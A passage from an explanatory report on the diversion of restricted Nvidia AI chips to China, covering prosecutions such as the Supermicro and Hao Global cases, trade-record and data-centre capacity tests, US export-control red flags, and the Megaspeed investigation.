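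Company-1 was a foreign buyer, but Hao Global was American, so Hao Global's purchases were domestic sales and required no export licence. Hsu acknowledged in writing that the goods could not leave the United States without a licence. The important false statements came later, in the shipping papers.

Hsu made his first sale, of $10.8 million worth of chips, in late 2024. He travelled to North Carolina on 12 November to inspect the chips, then sent paperwork that described them as "Computer Servers". The chips left for Singapore on 25 November and then went on to Hong Kong. Other shipments went through Malaysia, and some papers described the contents as adapter modules or adapter cards. In February 2025, Commerce Department agents stopped a shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta.

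By May 2025, Hsu and Hao Global had bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth of chips and had paid $53 million. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China. Epoch AI, drawing on the plea agreement, puts that at 1,776 chips, enough to fill 222 standard servers. Ganjei said the investigation had kept roughly another $100 million worth from leaving. Because the $50 million delivered is close to the $53 million paid, Hsu's customers seem to have received most of what they paid for before the government stepped in. The investigation mainly prevented further purchases.

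Prosecutors announced charges against two other men at the same time. Fanyue "Tom" Gong allegedly hired workers at a New Jersey warehouse to replace Nvidia's labels on the chips with labels for a nonexistent company, "SANDKYAN". An undercover agent watched them do it on 12 May 2025, and federal agents seized more than $30 million in equipment the next day. Benlin Yuan, an executive at a Virginia company owned by a Beijing firm, allegedly helped recruit inspectors for mislabelled chips and told them not to reveal that the goods were going to China. Both men were in custody awaiting trial in December 2025.

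Covering Katy News describes their schemes as separate from Hsu's, but prosecutors allege that both men had ties to the Hong Kong logistics company that helped pay for Hsu's chips. If so, one Hong Kong company may have been receiving goods from several American sources.

### Other prosecutions

Some other cases involve the same method with different kinds of buyer. The U.S. Department of Justice has charged a Chinese national named Zheng and two Americans, Kelly and English, with plotting from about May 2023 to obtain servers from a Californian hardware company. They allegedly named Thai companies as the buyers of servers meant for China. This is very likely the scheme through Thailand, made public in March 2026, that Bloomberg describes as thwarted.

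In August 2025, federal agents arrested Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, two Chinese nationals living in the United States. Prosecutors accuse them of using a California company to send tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips to China, partly through Malaysia and Singapore, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese Nationals Used US Firm to Illegally Export Chip Tech to China* (2025).

A case involving a company called Janford Realtor is smaller still, with only 400 A100s by Epoch AI's count. So there was demand in China even for a model that Nvidia had long since replaced. The company's name suggests a real estate agency, which would have no obvious use for AI accelerators.

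Around the beginning of October 2026, prosecutors charged Greg Lui, a Californian technology executive connected with the company Earthmade, with sending $300 million of AI servers to China. If the charge is proven, he sent almost twice as much, by value, as Hsu tried to buy. Prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung recently indicted nine people over smuggling B300s, a newer model than any in the Supermicro indictment, according to a brief report in Tom's Hardware. The United States is therefore no longer the only place where people face charges for this trade.

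### Which steps recur

The best-documented cases compare as follows.

| Case | Buyer | Route | Disguise | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | Southeast Asian "Company-1" | United States, Taiwan, Southeast Asia, China | False records and leases, unmarked boxes, dummy servers | One guilty plea; one plea of not guilty; one defendant yet to appear |
| Hsu and Hao Global | Texan shell company | United States, Singapore or Malaysia, Hong Kong or China | False descriptions in shipping papers | Guilty pleas |
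| Gong | Not clear | Seized in New Jersey | Labels of an invented brand | Charged, as of December 2025 |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | Thai companies, in name | United States, Thailand, China (planned) | False purchaser | Charged |
| Geng and Yang | Californian company | United States, Malaysia or Singapore, China | Not clear | Charged, as of August 2025 |

In nearly every case, a buyer hides the Chinese customer and the goods make a planned stop in a third country. Smugglers often disguise the goods too, and the form of the disguise depends on whom they have to fool. Hsu's false descriptions would mislead a customs officer reading the papers, and Gong's labels would mislead someone who opened the box. The dummy servers hid the fact that the real machines had already gone, so that Company-1 could keep ordering. Only a buyer that wants years of repeat orders from one manufacturer needs such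 an elaborate disguise.

The supplier's role varies most. Hsu's supplier in North Carolina dealt with a customer who had promised in writing to obey the rules. At Supermicro, prosecutors say, a board member was helping the customer get past the company's checks. Questioning the buyer is much less useful if the people who pass on the answers are part of the scheme.

These cases aren't a fair sample of the trade. American prosecutors mostly find schemes that involve an American company, supplier or warehouse. A Malaysian trader who buys servers made in Taiwan and sells them to a buyer in Shenzhen also breaks US law, but is much less likely to be prosecuted.

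### Shipments in the trade records

Customs and procurement records can reveal some of the smuggling that never leads to a court case. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used them to trace three pathways by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users.

Some chips travel through Asian trading companies. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 each on average. That is roughly the price of one eight-chip server, so the typical shipment may have been a single server. The total value of the 50 shipments is less than 3% of what allegedly went through Company-1 in a few weeks of 2025.

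The total is small partly because C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly, so it would have missed Hsu's "adapter cards". The shipments it did count show that some exporters didn't disguise their goods. Vietnam and India appear in these records but not in the American prosecutions described above, which suggests that small traders use a wider range of routes than the big schemes do. Trade records can't show whether an exporter knew the law or had a licence, but a licence is unlikely because BIS's default throughout those years was to deny licences for such chips.

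Procurement records show that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, most of them for institutions with ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. The average price was about $30,000 per chip, well below the roughly $50,000 in the large deals, though the chips may have been older models. They were a small part of contracts worth millions of dollars, and the sellers were companies without the relevant credentials. Chinese law does not forbid these sales, so universities can name restricted chips in their purchasing records.

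The remaining pathway depends on who owns the buyer. C4ADS argues that Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, may have owners with ties to China. If its ultimate parent is Chinese, the sales to it may have needed a licence.

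## Which shipments to a third country suggest that the chips will be sent on?

Accelerators are useless without a building that can power and cool them. If thousands arrive in a country where no data centre could run them, someone probably bought them for use elsewhere. The inference is fairly strong because idle chips lose value so quickly. At the rate worked out earlier, a buyer with 3,500 of them in a warehouse loses about $72,000 a day. Few honest buyers would choose to take that loss, though some end up with idle chips anyway.

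### The capacity test

A simple subtraction turns this into a test:

unexplained remainder = imports − recorded re-exports − chips that known sites can power.

A hypothetical country has imported 5,000 B200s over two years and recorded re-exports of 500. Its data centres have 2 megawatts of capacity in halls with enough electricity and cooling for dense racks. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, the rule of thumb used earlier for a whole site, those halls can run 1,000 B200s.

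| Step (all numbers invented) | Calculation | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Imports | | 5,000 |
| Less recorded re-exports | | −500 |
| Less chips that known sites can power | 2,000 kW ÷ 2 kW | −1,000 |
| Unexplained remainder | | 3,500 |

The result doesn't depend much on the power estimate. Even if all 2 megawatts went to the chips and none to cooling, the halls could run only 2,000 of them, which would still leave 2,500 unexplained.

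The result depends far more on how complete the list of sites is. The 4,500 chips that stayed in the country would need 9 megawatts, so a single unlisted data centre of 7 megawatts would account for the whole remainder. A site of that size is small by current standards, and the survey of European data centres cited earlier would have excluded it because it counted only those of 10 megawatts or more. Suppose a country was running all 5,000 of its chips, but the list covered only 15% of its capacity, about the share that Epoch AI's cluster list covers worldwide. The test would still leave 4,250 chips unexplained. Grid connections and building permits are therefore a better basis for the test than lists of famous clusters.

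The test can also miss diversion in countries with ample power. If the invented country had 20 megawatts instead of 2, it could power 10,000 chips, so the remainder would be zero even if all 5,000 had left for Shenzhen. A large remainder is still evidence of diversion.

The destination of recorded re-exports also matters. The test subtracts these chips because they left openly and it counts only chips that have disappeared. But if the 500 re-exported chips went to Hong Kong, they are better evidence of diversion than any of the 3,500.

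Malaysia plans to collect data that would allow a test of this kind. In November 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government wanted data centres to disclose their operators, locations and GPU numbers, according to Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The aim is to check that restricted chips are for domestic use. The centres would also have to report their electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026).

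The electricity figures may be less useful than they seem. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* objects that the power draw of real chips varies and that the plan lacks physical audits. A meter reading of 1 megawatt could come from 500 busy chips or from more chips that are mostly idle, and an operator could replace missing accelerators with other machines that draw as much power. A building's maximum power supply is a more reliable figure than its use last month, because it limits how many chips could run there at full speed. But customers can book more power than they need. Johari gave the example of a data centre that books 100 megawatts and uses 50.

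He also said that some parties had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs and later re-exported them. Those buyers would have passed the capacity test when the chips arrived, so anyone relying on the test has to repeat it.

A seller can apply the same test to a single buyer, and has better information because it can ask where the machines will go. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (13 May 2025) treats it as a red flag if a data centre cannot affirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips. BIS advises sellers to get this in writing and to confirm it by visiting the site or hiring an independent auditor. The written statement alone is weak evidence, since Company-1, the buyer in the Supermicro case, allegedly lacked room for its servers and produced false leases.

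The guidance also recommends extra scrutiny of data centres that can run 10 megawatts or more of such servers, which is about 5,000 B200s by the same rule of thumb. Chips sent to a site that large may stay there and be used to train models for Chinese companies, whereas too little power at a site suggests that the chips will be sent on.

One of BIS's older red flags, on parts for military and space hardware, uses the same kind of arithmetic. A seller should be suspicious of an order for enough parts to service a hundred machines if the seller knows that the country has two or none.

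### Signs in the trade records

Researchers who lack a list of data centres can still look for unusual movements in trade.

A jump in a country's imports soon after a rule change suggests that buyers have rerouted orders they can no longer place directly. This is harder to judge for the October 2022 controls, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks later and demand for AI chips then rose in much of the world. An increase since 2022 is therefore weak evidence of rerouting unless the country's imports grew much faster than those of similar countries.

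The jump can also come just before a rule takes effect, as it did in spring 2025 for OBON, the Thai company reported to be Company-1. But honest buyers had the same reason to order early. The close match between OBON's imports and Supermicro's alleged pauses is better evidence because it is much more specific.

Imports often rise far above a country's past level when that level was low. A tenfold increase, from ten AI servers last year to a hundred this year, may only mean that one university opened a computing centre. The increase deserves more attention if the country, unlike Malaysia, has no construction boom to explain it.

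Matching exports are more direct evidence. If a country's imports of servers rise by $300 million, and its exports of servers to Hong Kong or mainland China rise by nearly as much a month or two later, the goods are probably passing through. The totals don't show whether the servers contained restricted chips, since companies can lawfully sell China many kinds of ordinary server.

Comparing the trade records of two countries can also help, because each shipment should appear as an export in one country's statistics and as an import in the other's. If China reports far more servers arriving from a country than that country reports sending, someone may have declared a false destination.

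Such gaps often have innocent causes. Importing countries usually include freight and insurance in the value of goods, while exporting countries usually leave them out. Goods exported in December may be recorded as imports in January. Many countries also record an import as coming from the country where it was made, rather than the country that last shipped it. A server made in Taiwan and sent from Malaysia to Shenzhen could then correctly appear in Malaysian records as an export to China and in Chinese records as an import from Taiwan. A gap that has existed for years is therefore weak evidence of smuggling, but one that opens suddenly in a single category of goods, soon after a new export control, is harder to explain in these ways.

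### Why customs codes don't isolate AI chips

All these comparisons depend on customs codes, which are too broad to single out AI accelerators. Most countries classify goods under the Harmonized System, in which the first six digits of a code have the same meaning everywhere. No six-digit code is specific to AI accelerators. A loose chip normally falls under 8542.31, which covers processors and controllers of every kind, including those for cars and washing machines. A complete server falls under heading 8471 with other computers. A board carrying accelerators may count as a computer part under 8473.30.

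The same accelerator can therefore enter a country under one customs code and leave under another. An analyst who looked only at processor shipments would see chips arriving and none leaving, even if a factory had built them all into servers and exported them.

Some countries add their own digits to product codes to separate more products, but these digits don't match across borders. Analysts can also divide the value of a shipment by the number of units. At Google's price per accelerator, the eight chips in an AI server cost $300,000, many times the price of an ordinary server, so a high value per unit suggests AI hardware. An average over thousands of mixed shipments would hide these high values.

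Records of individual shipments are more useful than national totals because they often describe the goods. A count based on those descriptions rarely includes shipments that did not contain chips, but it misses chips disguised as other goods. C4ADS, which counted this way, concludes that its findings almost certainly understate the traffic. That seems right, although the count cannot be used to estimate by how much.

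### The signs that BIS tells sellers to look for

National statistics don't much help a seller decide whether to fill an order. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists 29 red flags in *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* of the export regulations, and many of them apply to any product. One example is a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. BIS added five of the flags in October 2023, and its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added eight more. Most of these thirteen concern factories that make chips. The May 2025 guidance has 11 flags specifically for accelerators and the servers that contain them.

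The table groups the flags most relevant to diversion. BIS explains only some of them, so several of the reasons are inferences.

| Group | Sign | Source | Reason for suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Bought no advanced chips before October 2022, or far more afterwards | 2025 guidance | The buyer may have taken over orders from customers that the controls cut off |
| Buyer | The goods don't fit its line of business, or it has little business history | General list | It may be buying for someone else |
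| Buyer | Almost no online presence, or an English website that differs suspiciously from the version in another language | 2025 guidance | The company may exist only on paper, or conceal its main business from foreign suppliers |
| Buyer | Won't identify its headquarters or ultimate parent | 2025 guidance | A Chinese parent would make a licence necessary wherever the chips went |
| Buyer | Makes products for Chinese companies involved with supercomputers | 2023 rule | The chips may end up in those products |
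| Buyer | New customer whose senior managers overlap with those of a company on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist | 2024 rule | The blacklisted company may be buying under another name |
| Site | The data centre cannot affirm that it has enough power, cooling or space | 2025 guidance | The chips could not run there |
| Site | Unknown installation address, or a home address for a bulk order | 2025 guidance | No one can check where the chips will be used |
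| Site | The buyer declines routine installation, training or maintenance | General list | The supplier's engineers would see where the machines were |
| Site | Uncertain final owner or user | 2024 rule | The buyer may be an intermediary |
| Payment | Cash for a very expensive item that buyers normally finance | General list | The money may come from a hidden customer, and a lender would examine the project |
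| Delivery | A freight company as the final destination | General list and 2025 guidance | Freight companies move servers and have no use for thousands of accelerators |
| Delivery | Abnormal route, vague dates or unsuitable packaging | General list | The stated destination may not be the real one |
| Delivery | Evasive answers about domestic use or re-export | General list | The buyer may already plan to send the goods on |

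Hao Global, the Texan front company with the vacant office suite, would have matched several of these descriptions. The American supplier may not have seen all of these signs, but the general list was already in force. The 2025 guidance also explicitly covers domestic customers such as Hao Global.

The red flags are easy to find in a proven smuggler, but many honest companies show them too. One flag is that the buyer had bought no chips before October 2022. That is true of xAI, which built the Colossus cluster but was founded in 2023, and it would be true of almost any AI company founded since October 2022.

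Some signs are also harder for a smuggler to avoid than others. A smuggler can commission a convincing website in a week and register a company with a plausible name for little money. Several megawatts of electricity take far longer to arrange, and involve a utility company and a landlord whom a suspicious seller can call. Evidence about the data center should therefore count for more than the buyer's website or name.

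Some signs appear only after delivery. The 2024 rule covers requests to repair or upgrade a machine that would have needed a licence its user probably didn't get. If a data centre in Shenzhen asks for help with a B200 server, the supplier has to find out how the server got there before doing the work.

A seller who has seen no red flag may generally rely on what the customer says. A seller who has seen one must inquire about the use, the user and the destination, and then reconsider everything it knows. If the answers explain the problem, it may go ahead. Otherwise it should refuse the order or put the facts before BIS, for instance by applying for a licence. BIS usually treats an offence as more serious if the company has told its sales staff not to ask where the goods are going.

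The November 2026 rule extended the seller's inquiries to the data centre's customers. If the data centre cannot or will not give enough information about them, the exporter has a red flag to resolve before shipping, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the consequence more severely, saying that BIS will presume sellers knew of a prohibited use.

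Many honest data centres could have trouble saying who uses the chips they house. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) quotes Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, as saying that confidentiality agreements bind most Malaysian operators. Some provide only colocation, renting out space and power for other companies' machines, and may not know who ultimately uses the computing capacity. A colocation operator can still confirm whether the machines are there, which matters more for catching physical diversion.

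### Innocent explanations and how to check them

A country with server factories may import thousands of accelerators even if it has almost nowhere to run them. The 5,000 chips in the invented example would fill 625 eight-chip servers. An honest factory should be able to show that it shipped about that many servers to named customers, and that the serial numbers of the chips inside match those it received. A few chips may be missing because they were faulty or kept as spares. If the factory's records end with a sale to a trading company, the investigator has to ask that company for the same evidence.

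Servers may be in storage because they arrived before their site had power, especially when chips are scarce and buyers order early. In that case, the buyer should have a dated agreement with the utility and a building under construction. An inspector can also switch on a random sample of the servers and compare their electronic serial numbers with those on the labels. This would have exposed the dummy servers in the Supermicro case, which allegedly carried genuine labels. If the warehouse has too little power, the inspector can test a few servers at a time or take them elsewhere.

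A buyer's explanation for keeping chips in storage becomes less believable with time, because six months in storage wastes a tenth of the purchase price if the chips last five years. It is also less believable if the buyer keeps ordering more while the first batch is still in boxes.

Regional billing through purchasing offices can make a country look like a huge buyer, as it did with Singapore. To find out where the chips went, an investigator can check the delivery address, the transport documents and the customs record of arrival instead of the invoice address. If the chips went straight to a working data centre in Virginia, the apparent purchases need no further explanation. If they went to a warehouse in a third country, the capacity test applies to that country rather than the one on the invoice.

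A new data centre may be real but missing from lists of data centres, which are always out of date. Permits, satellite images and deliveries of transformers and cooling equipment can confirm that it exists. A government's approval of the project is much weaker evidence. Only 55 of the 117 data-centre projects that Malaysia has approved are operating, according to The Vanguard USA, so a buyer could name any of several dozen approved sites that can't yet run a server. The seller needs to find out when the site will have power, and then check that the chips are running there.

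Only that later check can catch buyers who install the machines and then remove them, as Johari says some have done. C4ADS also recommends verifying the end user after the sale.

### How much a red flag proves

How strongly a flag suggests diversion depends on what share of buyers are honest. Suppose 80% of buyers who intend to divert chips show a given flag, and 10% of honest buyers show it too. The table applies these invented rates to two groups of 1,000 buyers.

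| All numbers invented | 1 buyer in 100 diverts | 1 buyer in 5 diverts |
|---|---|---|
| Diverting buyers with the flag | 80% of 10 = 8 | 80% of 200 = 160 |
| Honest buyers with the flag | 10% of 990 = 99 | 10% of 800 = 80 |
| Share of flagged buyers who divert | 8 ÷ 107 = 7% | 160 ÷ 240 = 67% |

The flag distinguishes honest buyers from diverters equally well in both groups. But more than nine in ten flagged buyers are honest in the group where diversion is rare, while most are diverters in the group where it is common. A seller should therefore worry more about a thin website if the buyer is a new trading company on a known smuggling route than if it is a university spin-off in Finland.

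Suppose the seller then makes inquiries that clear 90% of the honest flagged buyers but also wrongly clear a quarter of the diverters. In the mostly honest group, 6 diverters and about 10 honest buyers remain under suspicion, so the chance that any one of them is diverting chips rises from 7% to 38%. In the other group it rises from 67% to 94%. The "high probability" standard for knowledge, summarised in Dorsey's *Commerce Extends US Export Control Restrictions* (2025), sets no percentage. A seller who shipped to the buyers with a 94% chance of diverting chips would struggle to deny knowledge. At 38% the legal position is less clear, but BIS still advises the seller to refuse the order or submit the facts.

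Several red flags together are weaker evidence than they would be if they were independent, because one innocent fact can cause them all. For example, a company founded last year is likely to have a short business history, a bare website and no purchases before October 2022.

Counting buyers can also understate diversion, because diverters may place much larger orders than other buyers. Company-1 would count as one buyer despite its $2.5 billion worth of servers. If 1 buyer in 100 diverts chips but orders fifty times as many as the average honest buyer, about a third of the chips go to diverters. Large orders therefore deserve a site visit even when few buyers are dishonest.

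Smugglers can also read the lists and may learn to avoid the flag in the table. If only 20% of them show it instead of 80%, then in the group where diversion is common, the share of flagged buyers who are diverters falls from 67% to 33%, and the number of diverters who go unnoticed rises from 40 to 160.

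## What does the Megaspeed case show about buyers that run real data centres?

The capacity test and most of the red flags work best against a buyer with nowhere to put its machines. Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, ran data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia and rented Nvidia chips to customers that included the Chinese technology company Alibaba, according to Thairath, a Thai newspaper. US rules generally allowed such rentals until November 2026, as long as the chips stayed outside China. Because Megaspeed had buildings, electricity and customers, it could answer questions that a front company could not.

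American and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether some of the machines went to China anyway. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. By early December 2026 no prosecutor had announced charges against it, and no court had found any of the allegations true.

### Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia

Megaspeed began in 2023 as the offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing company with state investors, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. Its founder, Alice Huang, committed in 2024 to buying $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips over the next year. Megaspeed won Nvidia's approval within four days of its creation, according to Bloomberg reporting carried in The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*.

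Four days is little time to find out who controls a company, and a licence would have been required if the ultimate parent was Chinese. In 2025 Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had any ties to China.

### Counting the chips

Between its founding and November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing about 136,000 GPUs, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data. That is roughly $33,800 per GPU, not far below what Google paid, so the dollar and GPU totals are consistent. More than half of the GPUs were Blackwells, the generation that includes the B200 and B300.

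The number at Megaspeed's sites is less certain. An unconfirmed figure for the GPUs that Nvidia catalogued there is about 86,000, which gives

136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000.

Epoch AI says only that the shortfall is tens of thousands of chips. If the shortfall were 50,000 GPUs, they would cost about $1.7 billion at the average import price. That is more than three times the $510 million worth of hardware that prosecutors say went to China in a few weeks of the Supermicro scheme.

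Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwells when they visited Megaspeed's data centres, according to Crypto News Navigator, which relays Bloomberg's findings. That is hard to reconcile with the count of 86,000 GPUs. If more than half of the 136,000 imported GPUs were Blackwells, fewer than 68,000 were older models, so the 86,000 must include at least 18,000 Blackwells. The two counts probably come from different dates, or the larger one includes GPUs in warehouses. If the visits came after most of the deliveries, more than 60,000 Blackwells were somewhere other than the data centres.

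Electricity supply gives a rough check on how many chips Megaspeed could run. Bridge Data Centres, owned by the investment firm Bain Capital, had set aside 68.4 megawatts for Megaspeed at a Malaysian site, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, that would run about 34,000 to 46,000 GPUs. All 136,000 would have needed 200 to 270 megawatts. Megaspeed had other sites, so the comparison doesn't prove that any chips were missing. But Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* reports that American officials noticed a similar mismatch between its imports and its disclosed capacity.

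### Where the other 50,000 could have been

The simplest explanation is that the missing hardware was in storage. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators that data centres often keep computers in boxes for weeks or months before installing them, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). An Nvidia official had earlier told Bloomberg that the company also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China. The official would not say whether the number in storage matched the number missing.

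But most of the Blackwells had arrived more than six months before Bloomberg reported the gap. In six months, 50,000 idle GPUs lose about $170 million in value, yet Megaspeed took delivery of another batch of Blackwells in late 2025.

Moving servers between countries could have inflated the import figure. If Megaspeed moved a server from Malaysia to Indonesia, both countries would have recorded an import, and the server would count twice unless someone removed the duplicate. That could explain a few thousand GPUs, but it would explain the whole gap only if Megaspeed had moved 50,000 of its 86,000 GPUs between the two countries.

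Megaspeed could also have resold machines to a local company, which would have been lawful if the company was a permitted user. Contracts that Reuters obtained raise a less innocent possibility. Mediafax's *Afaceri de 13,3 miliarde de dolari cu tehnologie Nvidia* (2026), a Romanian summary of that investigation, describes 110 contracts, orders, advances and financing agreements from 2024 and 2025, involving $13.3 billion. One is a refundable $2.12 billion deposit for 615 computing systems, associated with Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary. Another is a $1.52 billion order for 440 Blackwell systems.

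The deposit and the other order both work out at about $3.45 million per system. At Google's price per chip, a server with eight accelerators would cost only $300,000 and a rack of 72 about $2.7 million, so these systems were probably racks. If so, the deposit was for about 44,000 GPUs. It may have covered their full cost, since the amount per system matches the price in the other order.

The legal position would depend on what Apex was paying for. If it was buying the racks, the sale needed a US licence even if they stayed in Malaysia, because Apex has a Chinese parent. If it was paying in advance to rent them, BIS's advice at the time generally allowed the deal. The contract does not show how much equipment was delivered, however, and $13.3 billion is almost three times what customs recorded. Mediafax notes that the documents do not prove that anyone shipped equipment to China illegally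 or that Chinese companies used it remotely.

Nvidia's inspections were also incomplete. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia came to believe Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes". This would explain why Nvidia couldn't count some of the machines, but not where they were. A cloud company may want to keep a supplier away from its tenants' equipment to protect their data, but unopened boxes contain none. Megaspeed also risked offending the supplier its whole business depended on.

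### The chips in Shanghai

The best evidence for diversion comes from Chinese loan documents. The Straits Times reported in late November 2026 that they place Blackwell hardware at the Yangtze River Delta Project, a Shanghai data centre with links to Alice Huang. One company, Shanghai Shuoyao, had pledged a 72-chip GB300 rack as collateral for a 96 million yuan loan. Another, Shanghai Kezhan, had listed a GB200 server and 32 H200 servers at the same site. Bloomberg traced the rack's serial number to its Taiwanese manufacturer, Gigabyte, which declined to say who had bought it.

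A customs record suggests one possible route. In May 2025 Shanghai Kezhan received an $11 million shipment by air from Malaysia. The paperwork described the goods as "storage chassis", but the customs code was for computing servers, and each unit cost $264,108, a normal price for a server with Hopper chips such as the H100. The shipment therefore contained about 42 units, or roughly 330 accelerators if each unit held eight, which is less than 1% of the gap.

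Several facts connect the site with Megaspeed. In 2024 Megaspeed used an artist's rendering of the project to describe its largest data centre to investors. Shanghai Shuoyao says it provides services to Megaspeed, which it calls "ordinary commercial cooperation". The Chinese business outlet Caixin reports that Alice Huang controls the Tokyo company that ultimately owns most of Shanghai Kezhan. But Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed itself sent hardware to the site.

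The documents identify only a few hundred chips there, but they cover only machines pledged as security for loans. The developers have planned for as many as 800,000 servers, with a ratio of computing power to electricity that would be hard to reach with Chinese chips. These findings make it more likely that some of the missing 50,000 chips went to China, but they don't show how many.

### What the investigators and Nvidia did

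The US Commerce and Justice departments published a chronology of the case in November 2026, after newspapers accused them of letting it stall. The Department of Justice (2026) said that correcting inaccurate information was in the public interest. The table combines the chronology, as summarised in The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), with events from other accounts.

| Date | Event |
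|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation into Megaspeed |
| February 2025 | Singapore reportedly begins its own inquiry |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | BIS agents and Singaporean officers visit Megaspeed and interview Alice Huang |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list |
| August 2025 | Alice Huang leaves Megaspeed, according to the company |
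| 16 November 2026 | Commerce and Justice issue their joint statement |
| 23 November 2026 | Commerce adds Megaspeed and six other firms to the Entity List |
| 1–3 December 2026 | Jensen Huang and Nvidia's general counsel testify to Congress |

The Justice Department took over the criminal investigation sometime after the June visit. The departments also said that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), a conservative commentary, points out that the departments identified none of the 17 as a Megaspeed defendant.

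Singapore's police looked into whether Alice Huang had made false statements when buying servers but did not find enough evidence. They did conclude that she had deliberately given false information to play down her role in Megaspeed, and gave her a stern warning, according to HK01's *美商務部聯手司法部查Megaspeed 澄清調查遭拖延傳聞*. Singapore has barred her from entering while it continues to investigate Megaspeed and six other people. The authorities held her passport for eight months while asking the United States to help trace shipments, but two people familiar with the case told reporters that they received little help.

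Nvidia's "no sell" decision may not have stopped the supply. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, says Megaspeed kept buying chips afterwards, and asks whether the ban covered its subsidiaries Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International. The batch of Blackwells that arrived in late 2025 supports his claim, though Megaspeed may have ordered it before June. A ban on Nvidia's own sales also does little unless its distributors and the server makers apply it too.

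### The blacklisting and the missing footnote

US exports to Megaspeed now require a licence because it is on the Entity List, and BIS is likely to refuse one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that four agencies had wanted the listing for months and that Commerce controlled the decision. A Commerce official told Reuters that the other six firms, from Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, all had some link to Megaspeed, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal*. Apex was among those listed that day. Alibaba disputes the allegations about its subsidiary.

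McGuire argues that the listing has essentially no effect on Megaspeed's access to Nvidia's processors because it lacks a "Footnote 4" designation. That would extend the listing to foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, such as Nvidia's Taiwanese-made processors. Commerce had used the designation for Chinese companies it blacklisted over AI chips.

Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replies that a separate rule already puts advanced accelerators under US jurisdiction wherever they are made. The listing adds a presumption that BIS will refuse the licence required by the November 2026 rule. For H100s and Blackwells, this seems the better argument. But the omission may still let Megaspeed buy weaker foreign-made processors and networking chips, which a working data centre also needs.

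Unlike a shell company, a company with real sites can also lose its data-centre space and services. Malaysia's trade ministry said it would advise data-centre operators not to provide either to the seven firms. Bridge Data Centres had already ended Megaspeed's contract and given the 68.4 megawatts to another cloud company. Any machines Megaspeed had at the site then had to move or change hands, so earlier inspections there don't show where they are now.

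### The chief executive and his customer

Megaspeed became widely known in November 2026 because of news reports that Jensen Huang had had an affair with Alice Huang, to whom he is not related, and that American officials suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence. He resigned on 12 November. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump had lobbied for him, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026).

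The spying allegation is unproven. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that officials disagree about the evidence. Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had reached no conclusion. China calls the allegation groundless, and no court has found it true. It also doesn't show where any chip went.

The relationship matters to the seller's checks because Huang admits he did not report it to the board or the government. The board therefore had no chance to keep him away from decisions about a customer that was buying billions of dollars' worth of chips. He says he never gave Alice Huang sensitive information. When a senator asked whether the relationship had raised any red flags, he said no.

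Huang's testimony left it unclear who at Nvidia was responsible for checking Megaspeed. KPBS's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026) reports that on 1 December he told House members he had learned of the "no sell" decision only after it was made and did not know the reason. Two days later he told the Senate about the boxes and said that Tim Teter, the general counsel, had then put Megaspeed on the list. Lawmakers said Huang had described Teter as responsible for export compliance, but Teter, who testified on 2 December, told them he was not in charge of it.

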